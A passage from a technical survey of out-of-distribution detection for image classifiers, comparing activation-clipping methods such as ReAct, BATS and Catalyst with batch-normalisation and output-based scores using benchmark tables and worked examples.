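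*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) recovers this information from the last activation maps. One version replaces each channel's mean with its maximum, and the other adds a multiple of the channel's standard deviation to the mean, $\mu + \gamma\sigma$. The altered vector then goes through the network's final layer or into another existing score, so no detector needs training on out-of-distribution images.

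For Swin-B, they combined the vector with a score that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. Adding standard deviations cut the average FPR95 on five far-OOD datasets from 69.1% to 37.2%, while using maxima instead cut it only to 66.7%. Maxima had worked clearly better than means in MaSF, but those tests used ResNets and DenseNets and covered all layers, so the best statistic seems to depend on the network and the score.

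For Swin-B, Hassan and colleagues report a 25% relative reduction from the 49.6% of GEN, the best output-based score. For a ResNet-50 on near-OOD datasets, they report a reduction of only 2.6%. Standard deviations therefore add little when BN statistics are available and the foreign images are most difficult.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of features. Most of them use *layer normalisation*, which standardises the features $z_1, \dots, z_d$ of a patch by that patch's own mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

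$$\hat{z}_j = \frac{z_j - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The layer does the same calculation in training and at test time, so it doesn't need running statistics. Like BN, it learns a scale and an offset for each feature, but neither records what training images looked like. Comparing the output's mean and variance over a patch's features with 0 and 1 wouldn't help, since the layer gives almost every patch these values, whether or not the patch resembles the training data.

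A useful comparison must track one feature across many patches and images. Dong and colleagues average each feature over all the patches of an image, just as they average a channel over positions. They replace the running mean with the average over the training set, which takes one pass through the training images to compute. They do the same for VGG-19, an older convolutional network without normalisation layers.

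They trained each network's detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested it on datasets that the detector had not seen. The table gives AUROC.

| Network | SVHN | Textures | Cropped LSUN | Cropped ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, with BN | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| VGG-19, no BN | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-34, self-supervised | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

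The networks without BN do about as well as the ordinary ResNet-34. The best results come from a ResNet-34 trained without class labels, which fits Mukhoti and colleagues' account of feature collapse.

A detector of this kind can thus work without stored BN statistics, but a transformer's operator needs training images to replace them. If a developer releases the transformer without its training data, the operator has no stored mean activations to compare with and cannot compute scores such as DMS.

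## Using activation statistics to correct an output score

A detector can also keep an output-based score, usually energy, but change the activations used to compute it. These methods are based on the observation that an out-of-distribution image can get an energy score typical of in-distribution images because a few of its activations are far too large.

### How stored statistics can inflate the logits

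*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the features just before the logits in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All the features had nearly the same average and spread on ImageNet photographs, but on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the averages varied widely from feature to feature and some were very high. The final layer multiplies these features by its weights, so a few very large features can produce a large logit and a confident prediction.

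They trace the problem to batch normalisation, whose running statistics don't fit out-of-distribution images, so unusually large activations remain large after standardisation. DMS counts this deviation as evidence that the image is unfamiliar, while the energy score can count it as evidence that the image is familiar.

Sun and colleagues computed the BN statistics on a batch of foreign images and normalised those images with them instead of the running statistics. The features then had nearly constant averages and spreads, as they do on ImageNet photographs. The energy score's AUROC rose from 90.0% to 99.6% on iNaturalist and from 86.0% to 91.4% on Textures. An operator couldn't do this in practice, because it requires knowing which images are foreign. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because the ImageNet photographs presumably kept the running statistics. The two groups would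 then have been normalised differently, and part of the separation could come from that difference.

Mismatched running statistics can't be the only cause of the irregular activations, because Sun and colleagues found similar ones in networks with group normalisation, which standardises each image by its own statistics, and with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations.

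### ReAct

ReAct limits every feature $u_i$ to a maximum of $\tau$ and computes the logits from the result:

$$\bar{u}_i = \min(u_i, \tau), \qquad \bar{z} = W\bar{u} + b$$

The detector then applies the energy score to $\bar{z}$. Sun and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 90th percentile of the features on familiar images, which was 1.00 for their ResNet-50. FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 55.72% to 20.38%.

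Clipping can reverse a ranking, as in this example with three classes and three features. The weights are (3, 2, 0) for cat, (0, 2, 3) for frog and (1, 0, 1) for truck, with no offsets. An in-distribution photograph of a cat has the features (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). An out-of-distribution image has the features (0.1, 0.2, 2.5), the third of which is unusually large.

| | Logits (cat, frog, truck) | Log-sum-exp | Entropy (nats) |
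|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, original | 5.4, 2.1, 1.3 | 5.45 | 0.23 |
| Foreign, original | 0.7, 7.9, 2.6 | 7.91 | 0.04 |
| Cat, clipped at 1 | 4.8, 2.1, 1.1 | 4.89 | 0.34 |
| Foreign, clipped at 1 | 0.7, 3.4, 1.1 | 3.55 | 0.51 |

Before clipping, both scores rate the foreign image as more familiar than the cat. Clipping the foreign image's third feature from 2.5 to 1 lowers its frog logit by 4.5, and both scores then correctly rate the cat as more familiar. The cat's score also falls, because its first feature was slightly above the limit.

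Clipping helps when it lowers the features of foreign images more than those of familiar ones. For a normally distributed feature with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average reduction is

$$s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - m}{s}\right) - (\tau - m)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - m}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $m = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, doubling $s$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the average reduction from 0.04 to 0.20. Foreign features vary more, and Sun and colleagues also found that they have a long upper tail, which increases the reduction further.

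The clipping limit should be chosen carefully. The table gives averages over four far-OOD datasets (iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places), along with the accuracy of predictions from the clipped features.

| Percentile of familiar features | $\tau$ | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
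| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

When ReAct clips activations at the 65th percentile, it does worse than no clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they didn't need real out-of-distribution images. The operator can avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the prediction from the original features and using the clipped ones only for detection.

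Clipping also cut the average FPR95 of networks without batch normalisation, from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation.

### BATS and the learned scale and shift

ReAct uses one limit for all features and needs familiar images to set it. BATS, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, introduced in 2022, reads a separate range for each channel from the BN layer itself. It limits the layer's output $y$ to

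$$\beta - \lambda\gamma \;\le\; y \;\le\; \beta + \lambda\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the channel's learned scale and shift, and $\lambda$ sets the width of the range.

A BN layer standardises its input with the running statistics, then multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$, so the learned parameters describe its output. On training images, the standardised activations have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the outputs have a mean of about $\beta$ and a standard deviation of about $\gamma$ (taking $\gamma$ as positive). BATS changes an output exactly when the layer's input is more than $\lambda$ running standard deviations from the running mean. For example, if an activation has a standardised value of 3, and $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the layer outputs 1.7, and BATS with $\lambda = 1$ lowers this to 0.7.

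The lower limit, $\beta - \lambda\gamma$, often has no effect because the ReLU that normally follows the BN layer sets negative values to zero. Raising a very low output to this limit matters only if the limit is positive.

Zhu and colleagues describe the choice of $\lambda$ as a trade-off between variance and bias. Clipping makes the scores of familiar images vary less, so fewer of them are mistaken for out-of-distribution images, but it also distorts the features. For normally distributed activations, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the variance of the layer's output to 52% of its original value and, if the lower limit is negative, lowers the average after the ReLU by $0.08\gamma$. With $\lambda = 3$, more than 99% of the variance remains and the average barely changes, so BATS is almost the same as the plain energy score.

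With an ImageNet ResNet-50, BATS had an average FPR95 of 27.1% on the four datasets, compared with 32.2% for ReAct and 58.2% for energy. Most of its advantage over ReAct came from Textures (38.9% against 51.3%), and the two were nearly equal on Places. Clipping in the last of the network's four blocks produced almost all of the gain. Clipping in the first block alone slightly raised FPR95, to 59.1%.

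Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, found that the activations of many channels are strongly skewed. A symmetric range can therefore include outliers on one side and cut off ordinary activations on the other. Their method shifts each channel's range to correct for the skew, and adjusts its width according to how active the channel is and how well it separates the training classes.

### Catalyst

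ReAct and BATS remove misleading activation from the logits. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) also adds evidence from the activations to the score. It starts from the last activation maps, before pooling averages each into a single feature.

1. For each channel $i$, compute one statistic $f_i$ over the positions of its map: the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum.
2. Limit the statistic to $\tau$, a percentile of its values on familiar images.
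3. Add up the limited values of all channels.
4. Multiply the sum by the negative energy.

The score is therefore

$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_i \min(f_i, \tau)\Big)\, \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and a low value marks an image as OOD. Each version of Catalyst uses only one kind of statistic, because combining several brought no significant gain. With means, the method closely resembles the score of Guan and colleagues, which multiplies negative energy by one plus the average feature. The main addition is the limit.

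The features of the cat and the foreign image are channel means. Without a limit, these add up to 2.2 for the cat and 2.8 for the foreign image, so the foreign image wrongly gets the higher total. With each mean limited to 1, the totals are 2.0 and 1.3. Multiplying these by the original log-sum-exp gives 10.9 for the cat and 10.3 for the foreign image, so the cat correctly ranks higher, but only just. If ReAct also clips the features before the logits are computed, the scores are 9.8 and 4.6.

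The table gives average FPR95. The CIFAR-10 averages cover six OOD datasets, and the ImageNet averages cover the four used for ReAct. Two rows involve other methods that modify the last layer's computation. DICE keeps only the weights that contribute most to the logits. SCALE multiplies an image's features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
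|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.33% | 64.76% |
| Energy | 35.50% | 57.48% |
| ReAct | 29.76% | 30.77% |
| ReAct with DICE | 19.65% | 25.41% |
| SCALE | 21.05% | 21.89% |
| Catalyst, means | 24.85% | 28.42% |
| Catalyst, maxima | 16.59% | 29.89% |
| Catalyst, means, with ReAct | 19.88% | 17.02% |
| Catalyst, maxima, with ReAct | 13.19% | 17.64% |

Hassan and colleagues report that FPR95 is 32.87% lower on CIFAR-10 and 22.25% lower on ImageNet than with the best earlier method in the table. These are relative reductions. FPR95 falls from 19.65% to 13.19% on CIFAR-10, or 6.5 percentage points, and from 21.89% to 17.02% on ImageNet, or 4.9 points. The ReAct paper's headline reduction of 25.05% isn't comparable with these relative figures because it is a difference in percentage points, from ODIN's 56.48% to 31.43%.

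The CIFAR-10 average includes resized images that are prone to artefacts, but the gain isn't limited to them. In a test of Catalyst with a nearest-neighbour score instead of energy, using maxima cut FPR95 on images of house numbers from 13.7% to 4.5%.

For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the sum of limited channel means, which uses no logits, had an FPR95 of 39.4%, well below the 57.5% of energy, an output score. Multiplying the two lowered the FPR95 to 28.4%, so each contains information the other lacks. Clipping the features before computing the logits brought a further large improvement, which suggests that energy's poor result on these datasets was partly due to distorted inputs rather than the score itself.

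The advantage nearly disappears on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, adding Catalyst with maxima to ReAct lowered FPR95 only from 52.0% to 49.6%, while using means raised it slightly to 52.6%. Hassan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the similarity of the two datasets' last-layer features. Using means worsened the results of some other scores more. For example, multiplying maximum softmax probability by the sum of the means cut its AUROC from 88.2% to 71.9%.

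Catalyst depends on familiar images having larger sums than foreign ones. Hassan and colleagues prove that, under this and some further assumptions, multiplication widens the gap between the average scores of the two groups. This proof supports the method only weakly, and the case for it rests on the measurements, because multiplying every score by 10 would also widen the gap tenfold without changing the ranking of any two images.

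They also tried adding the sum to the score instead of multiplying by it. At its best, this worked about as well, but the best limit was at an extreme percentile, at or below the first for the ResNet-50, so the result was sensitive to the setting. ReAct can produce the same kind of score unintentionally. Sun and colleagues note that adding a constant $a$ to all of the final layer's weights leaves the class probabilities unchanged. It does change the energy score, because every logit, and therefore their log-sum-exp, rises by $a\sum_i \bar{u}_i$. With $a = 1$, the resulting score is exactly that of the additive version of Catalyst with means, applied on top of ReAct.

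### The entropy of a channel

Hassan and colleagues tested two more statistics, the median and the entropy of a channel. Channel entropy, which is unrelated to predictive entropy, measures how evenly the activation is spread over the positions in a map. They calculate it by dividing the activations in the map by their total and treating the results as probabilities. Familiar images tend to have lower channel entropy, presumably because their activations are concentrated on recognisable objects.

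On CIFAR-10, channel entropy alone reduced FPR95 to about 11%, which was 69% lower than with energy and better than any version of Catalyst in the table. But with ImageNet networks, it was about level with energy for a ResNet-50 (56.7% against 57.5%) and worse for a DenseNet-121 (53.1% against 50.7%). Hassan and colleagues left channel entropy out as unreliable. The median made detection worse throughout. With one CIFAR-100 network, for instance, images of house numbers had higher medians than familiar images, the opposite of what the method requires.

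### DAVIS compared with Catalyst

DAVIS, which the same group published a month earlier, puts the same channel statistics into the feature vector, so a changed channel affects each class according to that class's weight. Catalyst does not change the logits. It sums the statistics across channels before multiplying the score, so its correction cannot reflect which classes a strong channel response supports.

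DAVIS raises features and ReAct lowers them, but both can help detect out-of-distribution inputs because they act on different channels. DAVIS raises features most where a feature map has a strong local peak, which is more common in familiar images, while ReAct lowers only the largest features.

Neither DAVIS nor Catalyst is clearly better. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DAVIS using maxima, combined with DICE, had an average FPR95 of 10.5%, compared with 13.2% for the best version of Catalyst. On the four ImageNet datasets with a ResNet-50, DAVIS using standard deviations, combined with SCALE, had 20.2%, compared with 17.0% for Catalyst. The comparison is loose because DAVIS and Catalyst were combined with different methods. DAVIS also has results for newer networks such as Swin-B, whereas Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst only on convolutional networks.

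### When clipping discards evidence

Clipping ignores how far a feature exceeds the limit. In the three-feature example, the foreign image would get the same ReAct score whether its third feature were 1.5 or 15, although 15 would be far stronger evidence that something is wrong. A feature-based detector such as DMS could use that evidence if it measured the activations before clipping.

Clipping can even make a foreign image look more familiar. If all classes have a weight of −1 for a channel, lowering its feature from 2.5 to 1 raises every logit, and therefore their log-sum-exp, by 1.5. Clipping can also remove strong, informative responses to familiar images, a loss that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Their CIFAR results may reflect this loss. On Tiny ImageNet, BATS had a higher FPR95 than plain energy with all four networks, and in one case the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.2%.

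Other groups have also found mixed results for ReAct. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on the OpenOOD benchmark, which includes near-OOD data. ReAct lowered FPR95 from 50.5% to 42.5% for an ImageNet ResNet-50 but raised it from 48.2% to 51.1% for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that ReAct worsened the average result of all nine output-based scores it tested on two convolutional networks, although it helped in some CIFAR-100 cases. That study clipped activation maps before the last pooling layer instead of clipping the pooled features, which may account for part of the difference.

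Guglielmo and Masana propose a more drastic correction. Their method replaces an image's largest feature with the average largest feature of familiar images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, and only their order differs. This discards the total, spread and maximum of the features, yet it cut the energy score's FPR95 from 48.2% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet. Since all images end up with the same total, these gains can't come from the signal that Catalyst uses. Raising features that were too low and lowering those that were too high each helped separately, but ReAct only lowers high features.

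The method also works when features can be negative, as in many recent networks that don't end in a ReLU. For ConvNeXt-B, one such network, it lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 93.3% to 45.3%. Multiplying by a sum of channel means is risky there because the sum can be close to zero or negative, and a negative factor reverses the ranking of the energy scores.

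## Measured results on unfamiliar classes and datasets

Begon and Geurts (2021) made the most direct comparison of predictive entropy with batch-normalisation scores, computing both on the same networks. They trained a ResNet-50, a wide ResNet and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, three times each from different starting points, and used one published ImageNet model of each architecture. They used no images to tune the scores. The OOD data were Gaussian noise, house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Tiny ImageNet and LSUN scenes. For the ImageNet networks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 replaced Tiny ImageNet.

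### Entropy and BN scores on the same networks

The table gives AUROC for the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. DMS measures how far an image's channel means are from the stored means, and DSS-EXT counts the channels with an extreme spread.

| OOD images | Entropy | DMS | DSS-EXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 89.1% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| SVHN | 92.5% | 80.3% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | 91.4% | 94.0% | 66.9% |
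| Tiny ImageNet | 87.5% | 34.2% | 66.8% |
| LSUN | 90.6% | 22.7% | 62.9% |

Entropy is never the best detector of noise or digits here, but its score never falls below 87%. The BN scores range from perfect to worse than guessing. They are high for images that look nothing like photographs, but low for photographs of other subjects. DMS also varies between training runs of the same network, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points on house numbers.

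The BN scores did best when DSS-EXT was used to detect house numbers, with an AUROC between 95% and 98% for all three architectures on both CIFAR datasets. Entropy reached 93% to 94% with CIFAR-10 but only 74% to 81% with CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 networks misclassify about a quarter of their own test images and are often unsure about them, so high entropy is a weaker sign of an unfamiliar image. The spread of a channel's activations doesn't depend on how well the classifier separates similar classes, such as oak and maple.

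On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, DMS beat entropy on five of the seven OOD datasets, including CIFAR-10 (87.0% against 84.4%). The network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so Begon and Geurts had to enlarge the 32 × 32 CIFAR images sevenfold. They acknowledge that resizing artefacts may help detection, and DMS may have been detecting the resulting blur. On LSUN's photographs, which needed no enlargement, DMS scored 38.2% and entropy 77.5%.

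Entropy has a weakness that the BN scores mostly avoid. Begon and Geurts paused the training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at several points and computed the scores each time.

| Training accuracy when paused | Test accuracy | Entropy on noise | DSS-EXT on noise | Entropy on SVHN | DSS-EXT on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.2% | 42.8% | 94.7% | 81.7% | 95.3% |
| 95% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
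| 97.5% | 93.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Full training | 94.1% | 89.1% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 97.7% |

Late in training, the network reduced its loss mainly by becoming more confident in its predictions. This added little accuracy and made predictive entropy a worse detector, while DSS-EXT's detection performance hardly changed.

### Why an AUROC can fall below 50%

On LSUN, DMS has an AUROC of 22.7%, so an LSUN photograph gets a higher DMS than a CIFAR-10 photograph in fewer than a quarter of pairs. The score separates the two datasets, but in the wrong order. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the LSUN average would be about one standard deviation below the CIFAR-10 average.

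One possible reason is that a scene fills the frame with varied content, so its channel averages are close to the running means. For an airplane against an empty sky, many channel averages are far from the running means, even though airplanes are one of the ten classes.

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on LSUN to 77.3% and lower it on noise to zero. Without foreign images, an operator can't know which direction to use, so Begon and Geurts treat results below 50% as failures. An operator with familiar images could flag scores that are unusual in either direction, as in the typicality test. Under the same normal assumption, if a one-sided test in the right direction has an AUROC of $p$, the two-sided test has

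$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For LSUN that is 65%, so much of the signal disappears when the direction is unknown.

The most extreme reversals come from the CIFAR-100 networks. On house numbers, DMS scored 84.7% with the wide ResNet, 3.4% with the DenseNet and 0.25% with the ResNet-50. These figures need some caution because the results for the input version of DMS are inconsistent. It uses only the input normalisation, so its scores can't depend on the network, yet its AUROC on LSUN is 32.7% for two of the CIFAR-100 networks and 42.7% for the third. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC drops from 52.9% with CIFAR-10 to 16.5% with CIFAR-100, although both CIFAR datasets come from the same parent collection. A difference in how the images were prepared could explain part of this.

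### Misclassified images and unseen classes

Entropy also helps find familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Its AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones was 92% to 93% for the CIFAR-10 networks and 86% to 87% for the CIFAR-100 ones. DSS-EXT was close to chance, at 48% to 57%. DMS scored 30% to 40%, so misclassified images tended to lie slightly closer to the stored means than correctly classified ones. Begon and Geurts conclude that the networks' mistakes don't come from statistical outliers.

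This matters to an operator who wants to reject every unreliable prediction, whatever the cause. When Begon and Geurts counted misclassified familiar images as inputs to reject, entropy's average AUROC for the ResNet-50 rose by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 points on CIFAR-100, while DMS's fell by between one and two points on each. Entropy's false alarms therefore include some familiar images that the network misclassified.

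The two kinds of score differ most on new classes from the same source. Begon and Geurts trained a ResNet-50 on each half of the CIFAR-10 classes in turn, and the table gives the AUROC for detecting the held-out half.

| Score | Trained on airplane, car, bird, cat, deer | Trained on the other five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 77.9% | 87.8% |
| DMS | 32.3% | 37.0% |
| DSS-EXT | 48.7% | 58.9% |

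Entropy is far from perfect here, but the BN scores are nearly useless. The ten-point gap between the two halves is also a reason to be cautious about small benchmarks, since both networks were over 95% accurate.

### A sum of fourteen scores

Because each score failed somewhere, Begon and Geurts also tried adding them up. Their summed indicator, 1C-Sum, combines fourteen scores, of which four use BN statistics and the rest use the logits, the probabilities or the last feature vector. The scores have very different scales, so each must first be standardised, and with no familiar images available they estimated the means and standard deviations on uniform random noise:

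$$S_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{14} \frac{h_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is one score, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on the noise. Noise is a poor substitute for photographs, but it only has to bring the scores into comparable ranges.

Begon and Geurts ranked 20 detectors in each of nine combinations of network and training set. The average ranks were 4.9 for 1C-Sum, 6.7 for ODIN, 10.0 for entropy, 11.6 for DSS-EXT and 12.3 for DMS. Only a linear classifier trained on examples of the foreign data did better than 1C-Sum. Among the detectors without such training, 1C-Sum came first in five combinations and was never far behind in the other four.

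Most of the advantage of batch-normalisation statistics over entropy comes from images that are easy to tell apart from photographs. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the method scored 97.8% on both noise and house numbers, well above entropy, but 88.9% on Tiny ImageNet, only 1.3 points above entropy. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, its AUROC on LSUN was 61.8%, almost 16 points below entropy. Noise, digits and clothing make up a large share of the test data, and the method would have ranked lower on a benchmark with more photographs.

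On the unseen CIFAR-10 classes, including the BN scores lowered the sum's AUROC. Removing them raised it from 71.3% to 76.2% on one half and from 84.3% to 87.7% on the other, which is still no better than entropy alone. Even the linear classifier, whose weight and sign for each score were fitted using half of the out-of-distribution images, reached only 90.8% on Tiny ImageNet with the ResNet-50.

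### OpenOOD and later comparisons

The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues covers many more detectors and puts more weight on near-OOD data. Its main results include neither plain entropy nor any score that compares activations with BN running statistics. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a reasonable stand-in for entropy, since the two stayed within one point of each other in every test of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. DMS has no comparable stand-in, because the benchmark's feature-based detectors build their reference from training images.

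The table includes three methods not described earlier. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an image's feature vector to the closest ones in the training set. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together from the distance to each class, which reduces the influence of features that vary for reasons unrelated to class. ASH removes the smallest activations in a late layer and rescales the rest before computing the energy score. Each cell gives AUROC on near-OOD data, then on far-OOD data.

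| Method | Evidence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | Output | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
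| Gram matrices | Features | 58.7 / 71.7 | 51.7 / 73.4 | 61.7 / 79.7 |
| ReAct | Both | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | Both | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector is five points worse than MSP on near-OOD data and five points better on far-OOD data. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally, with simple output scores competitive on near-OOD data but poor on far-OOD data, and Mahalanobis distance weak on near-OOD data. The trade-off does not appear on CIFAR-10, where nearest neighbours beat both output scores on both kinds of data.

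The low figures for Gram matrices are hard to reconcile with the 99.5% that Sastry and Oore reported on images of house numbers. The benchmark averages results over four far-OOD datasets. If one of them had reached 99.5%, the other three would still have averaged only 62%. Differences in implementation may partly explain the discrepancy.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest why distance-based detectors are weak on near-OOD data. These detectors assume that OOD images land far from the training images in feature space, but an image from the same domain with an unfamiliar class often lands close by. Some training images make this worse because their features are extreme. In the feature channel that the researchers plot, these images lie closer to near-OOD images than to ordinary familiar ones. Their method limits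 each stored feature to a range around its training mean, much as BATS does, but it changes the reference data rather than the test image. It cut the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 by 5.65% on iNaturalist, which they treat as near-OOD. The current version of OpenOOD classes that dataset as far-OOD, so the result provides little evidence about the most difficult cases.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method leads on every dataset, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that this is still true. A detector's rank can change greatly between datasets. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked the OpenOOD detectors by their average over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. Nearest neighbours fell from first on CIFAR-10 to sixteenth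 on ImageNet, while ASH rose from seventeenth to second. In a separate test on eight OOD datasets, one version of ASH had an AUROC of 90.3% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 but 18.5% with a vision transformer, so changing the network reversed its ranking almost as badly as DMS's.

Mondal and colleagues also propose a detector that performs more consistently across benchmarks. It passes each last-layer feature through a function made of three straight segments, which can imitate clipping, the removal of small values and several other corrections, and then computes the energy score. It ranked third, third, second and first on the four OpenOOD benchmarks, and was the only method in the top three on all four. On ImageNet it reached 78.2% on near-OOD data and 96.2% on far-OOD data.

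Two details weaken this result. Third place on CIFAR-100 depends on a lead of 0.07 points (an average of 80.60% against 80.53% for the next method), while the stated standard deviation is above one point. The function also has seven parameters, which the researchers tuned on both familiar and foreign images. For ImageNet, the foreign images came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test datasets. The benchmark's rules allow this, and other detectors tune their settings on the same images, but an operator who doesn't know what foreign inputs will look like can't tune a detector this way.

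### The effect of the training recipe

Most benchmarks test one standard network per dataset. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50 models that share an architecture and training data but differ in training recipe. It uses eight OOD datasets.

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detection, as earlier studies had suggested, but only up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%. Up to that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, which shows no general benefit from the extra accuracy but is too close to zero to show much harm on average.

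ReAct and SCALE became clearly worse on the most accurate models, while Gram matrices and GEN, an output score based on a generalised form of entropy, barely changed. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the declines to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits. ReAct and SCALE rely on the activation patterns of conventionally trained networks, so they perform worse when those patterns change.

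The researchers describe detectors based on geometry or statistics as comparatively stable, but a stable detector can still perform poorly. Gram matrices, for example, were among the weakest detectors on the standard ResNet-50 in OpenOOD. Output-based detectors can also remain stable when the recipe changes, as GEN did. None of the 21 detectors used BN running statistics, so the stability of DMS and DSS-EXT remains untested.

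### Atypical features, unconfident predictions and foreign inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix these failures. A feature-based detector tests whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, while an output-based detector tests whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Neither is the same as testing whether the image came from another distribution, and each detector makes an error whenever its test and that one would give different results.

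In one example of feature-based detection, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified these with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, a clear case of feature collapse. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on the striped patterns in the Textures dataset as on ImageNet photographs, and every output score tested was close to guessing. Output scores can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which gives a classifier good reason to be unsure. Output scores distinguished these photographs from a set of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

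Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last-layer features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar examples to train on. They treat the classifier's error as an estimate of the lowest error any feature-based method could achieve. It was over 5% on their most difficult dataset, even for a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data.

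A second source of error is the choice of features. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular foreign dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one dataset were poor for others, so tuning can remove this error only if the operator already knows what the foreign images look like.

Describing the training data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection. In a one-variable example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Squared distance from the correct mean, 0, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Squared distance from a very large negative number gives 92.1%, because it rises steadily with the value and so never flags low values, which are nearly always familiar. DMS also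 squares deviations from the stored mean, so it too detects unfamiliar inputs less well than it could if the direction of the shift were known.

Li and colleagues tested whether combining features and outputs improves detection, since the two may fail on different images. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or the most difficult dataset. In OpenOOD, training the classifier to be unsure on a collection of out-of-distribution images raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 88.3%, while the best detector on an ordinarily trained network reached 81.1%. Li and colleagues agree that this training improves detection of most unfamiliar classes, but in their experiment it also lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than ten percentage points.

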